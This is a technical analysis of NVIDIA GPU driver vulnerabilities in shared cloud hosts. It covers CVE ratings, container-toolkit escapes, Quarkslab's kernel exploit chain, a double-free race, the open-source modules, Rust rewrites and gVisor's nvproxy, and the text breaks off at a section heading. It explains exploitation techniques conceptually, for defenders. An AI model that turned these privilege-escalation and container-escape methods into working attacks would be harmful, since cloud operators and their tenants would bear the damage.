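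Cybersecurity Help places all 15 of the May flaws in the lowest category of its own scale, while TechRadar notes that most carry a "high-severity" label. An operator who prioritizes updates by severity could therefore install the same driver immediately or delay it for months, depending on which rating they use.

Scores are also lower for vulnerabilities that require local access. This makes sense for a company laptop, where an attacker usually has to get onto the machine first, but a GPU cloud's customers pay for local access. If CVE-2026-24190 were rated as exploitable over the network, with everything else the same, it would score 8.8, which is arguably a better guide for a provider whose customers bring their own code.

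### What CVE counts can show

A CVE count includes only the flaws that people have found and published. NVIDIA listed three display driver flaws in January 2026 and 98 in September. The driver is unlikely to have become thirty times worse in eight months, so many of the September flaws were probably already there in January. The single Linux flaw listed in January did not mean that the driver was safe.

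What a single CVE covers also varies. In January, NVIDIA assigned one CVE to an integer overflow in the Linux kernel module and another to an integer overflow in its Windows counterpart. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33218* (2026) describes the Windows flaw in almost the same words as the Linux one. In May, a single CVE covered a flaw on both systems. The two January CVEs could reflect a single mistake in shared code or two unrelated ones.

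NVIDIA's description of CVE-2026-24187 gives the affected system, the type of bug and the possible consequences, but it does not name the ioctl, object class or control command that reaches the bug. For someone running a sandbox, this is the most important missing detail. Without it, an operator using gVisor cannot tell whether nvproxy would block the attack or forward it to the host's driver.

Tenants may not be able to exploit some of the flaws. Cybersecurity Help rates CVE-2026-24198, a Linux race condition, as requiring high privileges, so an ordinary CUDA program might not be able to exploit it. The bulletins' totals count it the same as CVE-2026-24190, which needs only a normal user account. They also include Windows flaws that don't affect a Linux host. OSG's *HIGH NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers Multiple Vulnerabilities* (2026), a notice to research computing sites, identified the Linux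 driver flaws as the most relevant to its members. The notice's full list also covered NVIDIA's software for serving AI models.

Comparing NVIDIA's CVE total with that of gVisor or a hypervisor to decide which is safer would be equally misleading, because the products differ in size, in how many people examine them, and in which vulnerabilities their developers announce.

The October, January, May and September bulletins all listed flaws in the Linux driver, and ordinary users could exploit at least some of them. A provider should therefore assume that the driver it runs today contains serious bugs that NVIDIA has not yet fixed. Prompt updates shorten the time attackers have to use published bugs, but they don't protect against unpublished ones.

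### Container escapes without a driver bug

Two of the best-known security flaws in NVIDIA's GPU software were in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a program separate from the driver, so they do not belong in the driver's record. The Toolkit prepares containers to use a GPU by making the device files and NVIDIA's libraries available inside them at startup. It does this with root privileges on the host, while working with a container image that a stranger may have built.

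Wiz, a cloud security company, found both flaws. The first, CVE-2024-0132, was another time-of-check to time-of-use bug. The Toolkit checked a file path in the image, and a malicious image could change where the path led before the Toolkit used it. The Toolkit would then make the host's file system visible inside the container. The attacker could then use the control socket of the host's container software to start a new container with full privileges.

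The second, CVE-2025-23266, was simpler to exploit. The Toolkit ran a helper program on the host during startup, and the helper inherited environment variables from the container image. One variable, `LD_PRELOAD`, tells Linux to load a chosen library into a program as it starts. Wiz needed only a three-line build file to make an image that set the variable and supplied the library. The helper then ran the attacker's code as root on the host.

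NVIDIA rated both flaws 9.0, higher than CVE-2026-24187. Neither depended on a bug in `nvidia.ko` or `nvidia-uvm.ko`, so updating the driver would not have fixed them. An operator that gives containers access to GPUs has to keep track of both products.

### Public exploits and real attacks

There is much less public evidence of attacks on the driver than of flaws in it. In autumn 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* reported no known attacks using the bugs that NVIDIA had just fixed. The records for CVE-2026-24187 and CVE-2026-24190 both list "Exploitation: none". CIRCL attributes the second assessment to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and dates it to late May 2026. These assessments reflect what was known when they were made, and a careful attacker who breaks into a cloud host may leave no evidence to report.

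Quarkslab built a working exploit for the driver on Linux, and in late August 2026 a person or group using the name Nightmare Eclipse released another, called GreenSection. Antipov (2026) reported it on 31 August in *NightmareEclipse устал ломать Windows. На сей раз досталось Avast и NVIDIA*. Paganini (2026), in *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day*, said it demonstrated a memory corruption flaw that had no fix when the exploit appeared.

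GreenSection probably works on Windows. Arghire (2026) wrote in *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* that the exploits in this release open a command prompt with "System privileges", and System is a highly privileged Windows account whose Linux equivalent is root. GreenSection is therefore not good evidence about the Linux kernel modules, although a similar flaw could exist in code that the Windows and Linux drivers share.

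The most direct report of a real attack came in December 2026 from NHN Cloud, which runs South Korea's National AI Data Center in Gwangju. According to the company's account in *NHN클라우드 광주 데이터센터 해킹…“피해 규모 조사 중”* (이, 2026), an attacker used a flaw in an NVIDIA GPU driver to break into a container at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November. NHN Cloud later found signs that some customers' virtual servers on an affected hypervisor had communicated with outside systems. It had not found any leak of personal data.

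KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* adds that malicious code was found on some of NHN Cloud's hypervisors. That would make the breach much more serious than the loss of one container, but the company has not explained how the code got there. The attacker could have used the driver flaw again, a second flaw, or a stolen password.

The first step is also puzzling, because a kernel driver bug normally helps an attacker who can already run code on the machine escape a container, not enter one from outside. NHN Cloud may have condensed several steps into one sentence, or the attacker may have started as a customer or through another compromised program. The company has not named the CVE or the driver version, so outsiders cannot tell whether September's update would have stopped the attack.

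## How have driver bugs given attackers control of the kernel?

In 2025, researchers at two companies showed that an ordinary user of an NVIDIA GPU could take over the Linux kernel. Bastide (2025), of Quarkslab, did it on a laptop. *CUDA de Grâce* (Palmiotti and Lovejoy, 2025), a talk at the Hexacon security conference by two researchers from X-Force, IBM's security research group, presented an exploit that escaped from a container in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 9 October 2025, NVIDIA announced fixes for the bugs behind both exploits.

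Both exploits relied on the driver losing track of which memory was still in use.

### What happens to freed memory

A use-after-free is a bug in which code follows a pointer to memory it has already released. It often causes only a crash, but if the memory held the address of a function for the kernel to call, an attacker who refills that memory with chosen data can choose what the kernel runs.

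After a double free, the kernel's memory allocator may list the block as available twice and give it to two owners, which then overwrite each other's data. Or the allocator may give the block to a new owner between the two frees, and the second free then releases it while that owner is still using it. Either way, the result is usually a use-after-free, possibly in a part of the kernel unrelated to GPUs.

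### Quarkslab's first bug: memory without a GPU

Bastide found two bugs by manually probing the parts of the driver that allocate and manage memory. The first bug caused the crash when mapping memory that doesn't belong to any GPU.

The driver keeps a descriptor for each memory object, with a field that points to the object's GPU. For "deviceless" memory this field is validly null, meaning that it holds zero instead of an address. When the UVM module requested its own duplicate of such an object, the duplicating code also tried to set up access to the memory through the IOMMU, which requires knowing which GPU will use it. The code followed the GPU pointer without checking whether it was null.

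Linux responds to this kind of fault with an "oops", in which it kills the thread that caused the fault, logs a report, and tries to keep the rest of the system running. Ubuntu's *CVE-2025-23300* (2025) gives the flaw a CVSS score of 5.5, or medium severity.

Quarkslab calls the bug CVE-2025-23300, and Ubuntu's description of that CVE fits. But NVIDIA credits Bastide with CVE-2025-23330, which Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025101448* (2025) lists as a separate null pointer flaw. Someone probably mixed up the numbers, but this makes little difference to operators because NVIDIA fixed both flaws at the same time.

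### Quarkslab's second bug: a pointer to a freed stack

Each thread has a small stack in kernel memory, where kernel functions keep their working data while serving that thread. When a thread starts certain operations in NVIDIA's driver, one function adds an entry for the thread to a tree shared by all threads, and another removes the entry when the operation ends. The driver stored each entry on its thread's stack, so the shared tree contained pointers into the stacks of individual threads.

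This is safe as long as the second function always runs. An ordinary error doesn't prevent that, because a function that fails still returns to its caller, which can clean up. But in an oops, Linux kills the thread immediately, so the cleanup never happens. The deviceless memory crash happened after the driver had added the thread's entry and before it could remove it. Linux then freed the dead thread's stack, but the tree still had a pointer to it. The next time a program opened `/dev/nvidia0`, the driver followed that pointer, causing the use-after-free listed as CVE-2025-23280.

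Two driver bugs together let an unprivileged process read and write kernel memory, though neither seems especially dangerous alone. The first kills the process that triggers it and leaves most of the driver unusable. The second has no effect until a thread dies at a particular moment. NVIDIA told Quarkslab that fixing the first would make the second unreachable.

CVSS scores rate each flaw separately, so they don't show when one flaw makes another reachable. Rapid7 (2025) lists the use-after-free at 7.0, with high attack complexity. Anyone who put off fixing the crash, rated 5.5, because it seemed to allow only denial of service would have left the more serious bug reachable.

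### How the exploit gained root

Bastide exploited the use-after-free by replacing the freed stack with memory that an ordinary process could edit. The driver then read that memory as entries in its tree.

The tree is a red-black tree, a common structure that keeps searches fast by rewriting the pointers between entries as they are added and removed. Because the entries were false, one of these rewrites changed kernel memory at a place Bastide had chosen. Bastide used that change to replace the kernel's record of an open file with a fake one. Such records lead to a list of functions for the kernel to call, so controlling one let Bastide call other kernel functions and, through them, read and write kernel memory. The demonstration ended with the process changing its own user identity to root.

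Three of Linux's defenses made this harder:

| Defense | What it does | Why it was not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Random stack offset | Shifts the data on a kernel stack by a random amount at each system call | The driver wrote stack addresses into memory that the attacking process could read |
| Randomized structure layout | Shuffles the fields of sensitive kernel structures when someone compiles the kernel | Ubuntu's public debugging packages reveal the order |
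| Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) | Loads the kernel at a random address when the machine starts | Only 512 positions were possible, and the error code from an ordinary system call revealed the right one |

All three defenses hide information that an attacker needs, but none stops the driver from following a pointer to freed memory. The second defense would probably have worked better on a kernel the operator had compiled privately, because an attacker could not have looked up the layout in a public package.

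Quarkslab tested the exploit on a ThinkPad P14s with an NVIDIA T550 laptop GPU, running Ubuntu 24.04, Linux 6.11.0-24 and version 570.86.15 of NVIDIA's open driver. The exploit depended on precise timing and would most likely fail on a machine under constant heavy load. It also left a dead thread holding several of the driver's locks, so most later calls to the driver would hang. An attacker would therefore probably get only one attempt before the machine needed a restart, and other GPU users would notice.

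These limits make the published exploit poorly suited to a busy cloud server. They are weaker evidence that the bugs themselves pose little risk, because Quarkslab set out to prove that control of the kernel was possible, not to build a dependable tool. Quarkslab thought the exploit should be able to release the locks afterwards by using its new access to kernel memory, but did not test this.

Operators can also configure Linux to halt the whole machine after an oops, which would have stopped this exploit at the first bug. But any tenant who can crash the driver can then stop everyone else's work too.

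### The repair and the dispute over its date

NVIDIA fixed the first bug by making the duplicating code skip operations that need a GPU if the memory doesn't belong to one. It fixed the second by adding a way to keep a thread's entry in separately allocated memory, which stays allocated when Linux frees the thread's stack. ZeroPath's *NVIDIA Display Driver CVE-2025-23280* lists the first fixed versions as 580.95.05, 570.195.03 and 535.274.02. It also says that no exploit is public, but one has since been published.

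According to Quarkslab, NVIDIA's second fix seemed to use the safer method only in the function that duplicates memory, while other functions still kept their entries on the stack. Quarkslab had not tested those functions but thought an oops in one of them might cause the same problem. If so, another null pointer bug that caused an oops there could have replaced the one NVIDIA had fixed. This is a good reason not to dismiss null pointer flaws in later bulletins as mere crashes.

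NVIDIA and Quarkslab also disagreed about when to publish the details. Quarkslab reported the bugs on 18 June 2025. In mid-July NVIDIA replied that it could not reproduce them, and Quarkslab sent further explanations and a smaller test program. On 8 August NVIDIA said it would have fixes by mid-January 2026 and asked Quarkslab to publish nothing until then.

Quarkslab refused, because January was far beyond the 90 days that researchers normally allow. It kept to its planned date of 23 September but offered 30 more days if NVIDIA explained which products were affected and whether the fix would be a separate security update. NVIDIA asked for the extension, and the two companies moved the date to 23 October.

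NVIDIA released the fixes two weeks before that deadline without telling Quarkslab, and did not credit Quarkslab for reporting the use-after-free. It apologized and promised to correct the credit, and its acknowledgments now name Bastide for that flaw. Quarkslab published its article and a complete exploit on 14 October.

The deadline appears to have sped up the fixes, which arrived about three months earlier than NVIDIA had first proposed. But operators had only five days to install them before anyone could download a working exploit. That is not much time for a GPU cloud, because replacing the driver means stopping every job that uses it.

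### CUDA de Grâce: freeing the same memory twice

Palmiotti and Lovejoy targeted serverless GPU computing, in which a provider starts customers' containers on demand on machines that several customers may share. According to a review on a conference website, their bug was a race condition that led to a double free, and they built a reliable exploit and used it in a live Azure environment to escape from a container and take over the host.

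The bug is almost certainly CVE-2025-23282. NVIDIA credits Lovejoy and Palmiotti for two flaws in the October bulletin, CVE-2025-23282 and CVE-2025-23332, but only the first fits the talk. NVIDIA describes it as a race condition that an attacker could use to gain privileges, and GCVE's *CVE-2025-23282* (2025) classifies it as a double free. The second is a null pointer flaw, according to Cybersecurity Help.

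This kind of race happens only when two threads try to free the same object at nearly the same time. NVIDIA's bulletin does not identify the object, so the timeline below shows the general pattern, not the driver's code.

| Time | Thread A | Thread B | State of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds the object and sees that it is in use | | In use |
| 2 | | Finds the same object and sees that it is in use | In use |
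| 3 | Frees the object's memory | | Free |
| 4 | | | The kernel may give it to a new owner |
| 5 | | Frees the same memory, relying on what it saw at time 2 | Free again, even if the new owner is using it |

The code works correctly when the threads run one after the other. Thread A checks the object and frees it, then thread B finds no object and returns an error. The bug appears only when thread B checks for the object before thread A frees it. Ordinary testing can easily miss this because the gap between thread A's check and its free may last less than a millionth of a second. But an attacker controls both threads and can often retry until the timing works.

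The standard fix for this pattern is a lock. Thread A takes the lock before it looks for the object and releases it only after it has freed the memory and removed the object from the driver's records. Thread B has to wait for the lock, and when it gets it, it finds no object and frees nothing. The lock must cover both the check and the free, because if thread B could check before taking the lock, it could still act on an outdated result.

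NVIDIA's bulletin doesn't describe the fix. It was probably a lock, but developers can also fix such a race by counting an object's users and freeing its memory only when the last one has finished.

A single lock for the entire driver would prevent most of these races, but it would make all GPU programs on the machine wait for one another. NVIDIA's driver uses several locks instead, so its developers must decide which one protects each shared object, and one wrong decision can let an attacker take control of the kernel.

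stack.watch's *NVIDIA Linux Display Driver Race Condition PrivEsc* (2025) rates CVE-2025-23282 as highly complex to attack, as ratings for races often do. If the review is right that the exploit was reliable, that rating is little comfort, because the complexity is mostly a cost for whoever writes the exploit first. Cybersecurity Help went further and placed all six of the Linux flaws it listed that month in its lowest category, including the two that researchers had used to take over a kernel.

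The review exaggerates when it says that almost nobody else had done serious public work on exploiting this driver. Quarkslab had an exploit the same year, and Dave Airlie published one in 2012. The field is still small for software that runs on so many cloud machines, and the same people keep finding bugs in it. NVIDIA also credits Lovejoy and Palmiotti with finding CVE-2025-33219, the integer overflow in the Linux kernel module that the company announced in January 2026. INCIBE lists its score as 7.8.

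### Would a container's usual restrictions have helped?

A container's usual restrictions, such as removing administrator privileges, would have done little against either bug because neither attack needed those privileges. Quarkslab's exploit started from an unprivileged process, and stack.watch lists low privileges and local access as the requirements for CVE-2025-23282.

Hiding the host's files and processes doesn't help either, because the container still has the GPU's device files. An attacker could reach Quarkslab's two bugs through the same files that CUDA uses. A system-call filter has to allow CUDA's ioctls.

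Bastide's exploit, as published, would have failed in a container without access to a webcam. It replaced the freed stack with the laptop's webcam buffers, which Linux can share between the kernel and an ordinary process. Containers don't normally have webcam access, and a cloud server is unlikely to have a webcam. The two driver bugs would have remained, but an attacker would have needed another way to put chosen data where the stack had been. A cap on the number of processes might also have interfered with the exploit, because it started a great many of them to arrange kernel memory.

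Operators should make attacks harder by removing devices that a job doesn't need and limiting how many processes it can start. But these measures depend on the details of one exploit, and Palmiotti and Lovejoy reportedly escaped a real cloud container by a different route.

Once an attacker can write to kernel memory, the remaining restrictions offer little protection. Bastide's demonstration changed only the process's user identity, and it ran on a laptop, outside any container. The same write access would let an attacker change the kernel's records of a container's privileges and which files are visible to it.

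The Azure result is the more relevant one for cloud providers, but the "host" that Palmiotti and Lovejoy took over may have been a virtual machine running the containers and the driver, rather than the physical server underneath. Providers often run containers inside a virtual machine, and the review does not mention an attack on a hypervisor.

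## What did the publication of the kernel source in 2022 change?

Quarkslab could read the code it attacked because NVIDIA had published it three years earlier. Before May 2022, NVIDIA distributed the core of its Linux kernel modules only in compiled form, so anyone looking for bugs had to reverse-engineer the machine code. Publishing the source made bugs easier for both defenders and attackers to find.

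### What NVIDIA released in 2022

NVIDIA released the source with version 515 of the driver and let users choose between two licenses. The MIT license allows almost any use, including in closed-source products. The GPL, which Linux uses, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide its source.

The first release supported Turing (2018) and Ampere (2020) GPUs. NVIDIA considered the code ready for production on data-center cards but alpha quality on gaming and workstation cards, where users had to enable it with a special setting. The open modules need the GSP firmware, which GPUs older than Turing cannot run, so those GPUs kept the closed modules.

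NVIDIA did not publish the source of the GSP firmware or its user-space libraries, including `libcuda.so`. The open modules use the same firmware and libraries as the closed ones, and all the parts must come from the same driver release.

### From an option to the default

For two years, users had to opt in to the open modules. In July 2024, NVIDIA announced that its installers would use them by default from version 560, and it made them the only option on its newest hardware.

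| GPU generation | Closed modules | Open modules |
|---|---|---|
| Maxwell, Pascal, Volta | Supported up to driver series 580 | Not supported |
| Turing, Ampere, Ada, Hopper | Supported | Supported and recommended |
| Grace Hopper, which joins a Hopper GPU to NVIDIA's own CPU | Not supported | Required |
| Blackwell and later | Not supported | Required |

NVIDIA's *Unix graphics feature deprecation schedule* lists series 580 as the last driver series to support the three oldest GPU generations in its table. Every GPU that later series support can therefore run the open modules. In the same schedule, however, NVIDIA recommended the open modules for GPU virtualization only from the Ada generation onward, an exception that matters to cloud providers.

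Some features now work only with the open modules, including confidential computing, which is meant to protect a customer's data even from the operator of the host. A provider that wants confidential computing has to use the open modules even on a Hopper GPU, which could otherwise run the closed ones.

### Is the driver still proprietary?

The open kernel modules are no longer proprietary, and their license lets anyone read, change and redistribute them. The driver as a whole is still proprietary, because the modules are useless without the closed library above them and the closed firmware below them. Operators who worry mainly about the host's kernel still gain a good deal, because the modules are the part of the driver that runs in it.

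NVIDIA also keeps control of development. Its documentation calls the modules "source-published". NVIDIA develops them in a private code base shared with its closed drivers, then processes that code to produce the public version, according to SourceForge's *NVIDIA Linux Open GPU Kernel Module*, a page for a mirror of the source. Outsiders can submit changes, but NVIDIA decides whether to include them in a later release.

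The modules are also not part of the official Linux kernel. NVIDIA said in 2022 that the code did not follow the kernel's design conventions and was not a candidate for inclusion. The modules reach users without the public, change-by-change review that Linux developers give most drivers in the official kernel.

### What defenders gained

The release most clearly helped developers build filters. A year later, gVisor's developers published their design for nvproxy, which needs each command's exact number and the layout of its data structure. NVIDIA's header files supply most of this information. Without them, the developers would have had to reconstruct each structure from compiled code and recheck their work with every new driver version.

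Researchers can use the same headers to send requests that `libcuda.so` would never make, as Quarkslab did. They can also check NVIDIA's fixes, which is how Quarkslab noticed that one might be incomplete.

Operators can now fix the kernel modules themselves. An operator who knew about Quarkslab's first bug could have added the missing check, compiled the modules and installed them with NVIDIA's unmodified libraries, without waiting for NVIDIA's update. Operators could also remove features their service never uses, such as an unusual class of memory object. Few are likely to do either, because they would have to maintain the changes through every driver update and test them against closed libraries that may depend on a removed feature.

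Auditing the source also gives little assurance about a machine that runs someone else's compiled copy. NVIDIA's installer includes precompiled open modules, and it supplies their largest component, the OS-independent code, as a binary. Operators who want to run exactly the code a reviewer read have to build it from the published source.

### What attackers gained

Attackers can also read the source for bugs, and they can compare two releases to see what NVIDIA fixed. If the new release adds a missing pointer check to a function, the attacker learns where the bug was and can trace the function's callers back to an ioctl. Any machine still on the old release is then a target, even if NVIDIA disclosed almost nothing about the flaw in its bulletin.

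The October 2025 fixes were probably easy to recognize. NVIDIA added a new check to the `dupMemory` function and introduced a second function that it described, as quoted by Quarkslab, as a "new UAF-safe API". UAF usually stands for use-after-free, so anyone who read that description could tell what kind of bug to look for.

Debian publishes a comparison of two driver releases from 2025, 535.247.01 and 535.261.03, so that its developers can review the update. Such a comparison mixes security fixes with all the other changes, and an attacker has to pick out the fixes. That used to take patient work by an expert, but language models can now make it much faster.

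Keeping the source closed would have slowed this work but not prevented it. Attackers have long compared compiled files, which takes more skill and time than comparing source. NVIDIA also builds its open and closed modules from the same code, so a fix in the public source can reveal a bug in the closed version. Operators who stay on the closed modules get little protection from secrecy and cannot read the code they run.

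On balance, publication probably helps operators who install updates quickly, since they benefit from every bug that outsiders report. It probably harms those who wait for months, because they keep running old code after its flaws have been publicly documented.

### Worse code or more searching?

The long list of driver flaws in September 2026 could mean that the code had become worse or that people had searched it harder, and the bulletins alone don't show which.

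The age of the bugs would be the best evidence. NVIDIA has published a snapshot of the source with each release since 2022, so anyone who can identify the repaired lines can look for them in older versions. If most of September's bugs were already there in 2022, better searching would explain most of the rise. It would point to worse code if a large share of them first appeared in 2025 or 2026, especially since people have had less time to find mistakes in new code than in old.

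NVIDIA had to fix the use-after-free bug found by Quarkslab in the 535 driver series, which dates from 2023, and in two later series. The bug was therefore probably about two years old, or older, when Quarkslab reported it.

The Windows driver is a rough comparison because NVIDIA has not published its source. If publication were the main reason for the rise, Linux-only flaws should have increased faster than Windows-only ones. But the two drivers share code, so a researcher who reads the Linux source may also find Windows bugs. The published totals for September also do not separate the two systems.

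A third kind of evidence is how often independent searchers find the same bugs. Suppose one team finds 40 bugs and another finds 30, with 6 on both lists. The second team found 15 percent of the first team's bugs. If it also found about 15 percent of all the bugs, the total is 30 ÷ 0.15 = 200, of which the two teams have found 64. The true total is usually higher, because some bugs are easier to find and both teams will tend to find those. NVIDIA could make this estimate because it receives everyone's reports, but outsiders can't because they see only the bugs that NVIDIA announces.

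For now, more searching is the likelier explanation for September's jump, but the source had been public for more than four years by then. If publication contributed, it probably did so by giving new tools or additional searchers code to examine.

### The limits of outside review

NVIDIA publishes each release of the source as a single snapshot, and it warned in 2022 that outsiders' contributions might not appear as separate changes in the public history. Reviewers often have to guess why a line changed. In a project developed in public, a reviewer could look up the individual change, its author and usually an explanation, and could object before users received it.

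Outsiders also cannot read the GSP firmware. NVIDIA added 62 MB of it to Linux's shared firmware collection, according to Phoronix. That total includes separate files for different GPU generations, so it can't be fairly compared with the compiled core of the open module, which is about a tenth the size. NVIDIA signs the firmware, as Edera notes, so a researcher cannot simply modify it to record how it handles an unusual request.

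Moving code into the firmware has a security benefit, because a memory error there first corrupts the memory of a processor inside the GPU, whereas the same error in `nvidia.ko` corrupts the host's kernel directly. But only NVIDIA can examine that code thoroughly. Reviewers of the kernel modules can see that a tenant's values are passed to the firmware, but not whether the firmware handles them safely.

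### Glider: moving most of the driver out of the kernel

A smaller driver would reduce the amount of code that reviewers have to read and attackers can reach. *Glider* (Amiri Sani, Zhong and Wallach, 2014) proposed shrinking GPU drivers by separating isolation, which keeps programs from interfering with each other, from resource management, such as dividing memory into buffers and preparing commands for the GPU. Drivers usually combine the two.

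Only the isolation between programs has to be trustworthy, because a program that mismanages its own buffers harms only itself if it can't reach other programs' memory. Glider therefore leaves a small isolation component in the kernel and puts resource management in a library inside each application. The kernel component assigns the GPU and a portion of memory to one application's library for a limited time, and the library operates the hardware directly. When the time is up, the kernel component takes the GPU back and assigns it to the next application.

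This is safe only if the hardware meets three requirements:

- The hardware must be able to confine each application's GPU work to its own memory. An IOMMU does this for main memory, and page tables or a similar mechanism must do it for the GPU's own memory.
- The registers that an application needs for ordinary work must not also control isolation. Otherwise, a program could use them to change the limits on its own access.
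- The kernel component must be able to tell which application an interrupt (a signal from the GPU, for example that it has finished some work) belongs to, without complicated code.

Where a GPU fails one of these requirements, some of the management code has to stay in the kernel.

Amiri Sani and colleagues built a full version for an AMD Radeon HD 6450 and a proof of concept for an Intel GPU. The amount of trusted code fell by about 35 percent on the Radeon and 38 percent on the Intel GPU, while the attack surface fell by about 84 and 90 percent. The attack surface probably shrank more because the kernel still has to start the GPU, load its firmware and set up displays, which takes a lot of code that applications have few ways to reach. Performance did not suffer, and programs that called the driver very often ran faster because a library call takes less time than a system call.

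The design also had drawbacks. Applications took longer to start, programs with several processes were harder to support, and some devices could share their memory only in coarser portions. These drawbacks would matter in a data center, where many programs may share one expensive GPU.

NVIDIA's driver would not necessarily shrink by the same percentages. Amiri Sani and colleagues described GPU drivers of tens of thousands of lines, while the source package for NVIDIA's has more than a million. They reported that NVIDIA's GPUs had page tables for their own memory, which meets part of the first requirement. NVIDIA has since adopted a little of the same approach by letting applications submit commands through the doorbell without a system call. But the kernel modules still create and track every object, and much of the management code that left the kernel went into the GSP firmware, where other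 tenants also depend on it. Under Glider's design, that code would run inside the tenant's own process, where a bug would give an attacker nothing new.

### Nova and the case for Rust

Developers can also make a driver safer by writing it in Rust, whose compiler rejects most code that could misuse memory. NVIDIA employees and other Linux developers are working on Nova, a Rust driver for NVIDIA GPUs, inside the official Linux kernel.

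Rust would have made both of the bugs Quarkslab found harder to write. A Rust programmer normally declares a pointer that may be null as optional, and the compiler rejects code that uses it without handling the null case. The compiler also checks that data lives at least as long as any reference to it, so it would normally reject a shared tree that points into a thread's stack.

Drivers control hardware directly, so they still need some code that the compiler cannot check, which programmers mark as "unsafe". Faulty permission rules and flaws in the GSP firmware would also remain possible. Nova depends on that firmware, as NVIDIA's own modules do.

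Nova has two main parts. The Linux kernel documentation's *nova NVIDIA GPU drivers* describes nova-core as the layer that handles the hardware and firmware. A second driver, nova-drm, builds on it to serve programs. They are meant to replace Nouveau, an older community driver, on GPUs that have a GSP.

Progress in 2026 was steady, but much of it concerned basic functions. Danilo Krummrich's pull request for Linux 7.2 added support for starting Hopper and Blackwell GPUs and for unloading the driver properly. In July, developers were still reviewing patches that would let nova-drm get information about the GPU from nova-core, such as the size of the window through which the CPU can access GPU memory.

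Support for virtual machines advanced at the same time. *gpu: nova-core: boot GSP with vGPU enabled* (Wang, 2026) described the patches as part of a first milestone, and Krummrich accepted them a day after Wang posted that version. In November, *NVIDIA sube su vGPU a Nova y el kernel lo verá por entregas* (Maldonado, 2026) reported that part of the vGPU support would enter Linux 7.5 and the rest would not arrive before 7.6. Nova's design would leave out nova-drm on a host that only divides a GPU among virtual machines. Rust for Linux's *Nova GPU Driver* presents the small amount of host software as a main advantage.

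An operator who runs CUDA in containers cannot yet replace NVIDIA's modules with Nova. CUDA's closed libraries expect the interface of `nvidia.ko`. The program for the *Nova GPU Workshop* at the Linux Plumbers Conference listed interfaces for CUDA and other computing among the topics still to discuss in planning for 2026.

### A replacement for `nvidia.ko` made with AI

An unofficial project was the first to support CUDA. Its developers used AI to help reverse-engineer NVIDIA's driver and released nvdriver on 30 November 2026. It replaces `nvidia.ko`, is written mostly in Rust and runs unmodified CUDA libraries and PyTorch, according to Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* (2026).

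nvdriver shows that someone other than NVIDIA can rebuild the core module behind the existing interface, but its purpose is to remove restrictions that NVIDIA places on its cards and to make them faster. The second release, a day after the first, was still moving memory-management code from C to Rust. OpenNET's *Первый выпуск nvdriver, написанного на Rust драйвера для GPU NVIDIA* (2026) notes that nvdriver also works alongside NVIDIA's own `nvidia-uvm.ko`. A tenant could therefore still reach that module's C code.

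nvdriver was tested most thoroughly on the Tesla V100, a Volta card that NVIDIA's open modules cannot run, where it passed all 77 tests in a CUDA compatibility suite. Because the suite checks whether ordinary programs work, it provides little evidence of how the driver responds to a program trying to break it. Operators should therefore not rely on nvdriver to contain hostile tenants.

### Fuzzing the kernel interface

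A fuzzer tests software by running it with many unusual inputs and watching for errors. Fuzzing suits drivers well because attackers also send them inputs that no normal program would.

NVIDIA's driver rejects most random data in its first few checks, so a useful fuzzer has to open the device files, create a client and a device, and pass the handles that the driver returns into later requests. It can then alter one field at a time, free objects in an unexpected order, or make two calls at once. NVIDIA's published headers describe the structures it needs.

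The source also helps outsiders test the driver with Linux tools that record which parts of the kernel a test has reached and detect memory errors as soon as they happen. These tools depend on extra instructions that a compiler adds to the code, so before 2022 outsiders could not apply them properly to the driver's closed core. With the source, a fuzzer can keep the inputs that reach new code and derive further inputs from them.

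Several obstacles to testing remain. A test normally needs a real GPU. A crash can leave the driver holding its locks, as Quarkslab's did, so the tester may have to restart the machine before continuing. Race conditions appear only with particular timing. Outsiders also get no record of which firmware code a request reached, because they cannot recompile the firmware.

Public results from fuzzing this interface are scarce. Quarkslab found its bugs by manual probing, and NVIDIA's short descriptions of driver flaws leave out how anyone found them. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how thoroughly NVIDIA or anyone else has fuzzed the driver.

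*Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (Ibn Ziad and Kozyrakis, 2026) describes a fuzzer built by NVIDIA researchers. They tested it on 14 CUDA programs and found 43 previously unknown bugs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. The paper uses "kernel-level" to refer to CUDA kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU, not to the operating system's kernel. cuFuzz gives strange data to complete programs that call CUDA in the normal way, so the driver receives only the requests that NVIDIA's libraries make, while an attacker who bypasses those libraries can send it many others.

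## What does a sandbox above the driver still protect?

A sandbox can refuse some of an attacker's unusual requests before they reach the driver. gVisor does this with nvproxy, which checks each GPU call against lists of permitted calls for the installed driver version. gVisor also keeps most of the host's kernel out of the attacker's reach, which is the larger part of its value. But the host's driver still executes every call that nvproxy lets through, and an attacker can exploit a bug in the driver code that handles any of those calls.

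### How nvproxy handles a GPU call

NVIDIA can change its data structures in any release, so nvproxy first has to identify the driver version. During setup, gVisor's *nvproxy.go* (2023) looks up the host's version in a table and loads that version's rules, or stops with an error if the version isn't there.

Suppose a sandboxed program registers a GPU address space with the UVM module, which is request 25. The structure it passes includes the number of an open file, its connection to `/dev/nvidiactl`. In the gVisor version of 29 July 2024, which Debian distributes, nvproxy would handle the call roughly like this:

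1. The Sentry intercepts the system call, so the driver doesn't receive the program's original request.
2. nvproxy looks for request 25 in its list of UVM ioctls. If the request were missing, nvproxy would log a warning and return an error.
3. nvproxy copies the structure into the Sentry's memory.
4. Inside the sandbox the open file may be number 7, while the matching file on the host is number 31. nvproxy checks that number 7 is an NVIDIA device file and writes 31 into its copy.
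5. nvproxy sends request 25 to the host's driver with the edited copy.
6. nvproxy changes 31 back to 7 and copies the structure, which now contains the driver's answer, to the program.

When a structure contains pointers to further data, nvproxy also has to copy that data and replace the pointers, because the program's addresses aren't valid in the Sentry.

gVisor slows GPU programs only slightly. In *Running Stable Diffusion on GPU with gVisor*, Perot (2023) explained that these programs make relatively few system calls and exchange most data with the GPU through shared memory, where gVisor adds no overhead.

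### What the lists stop

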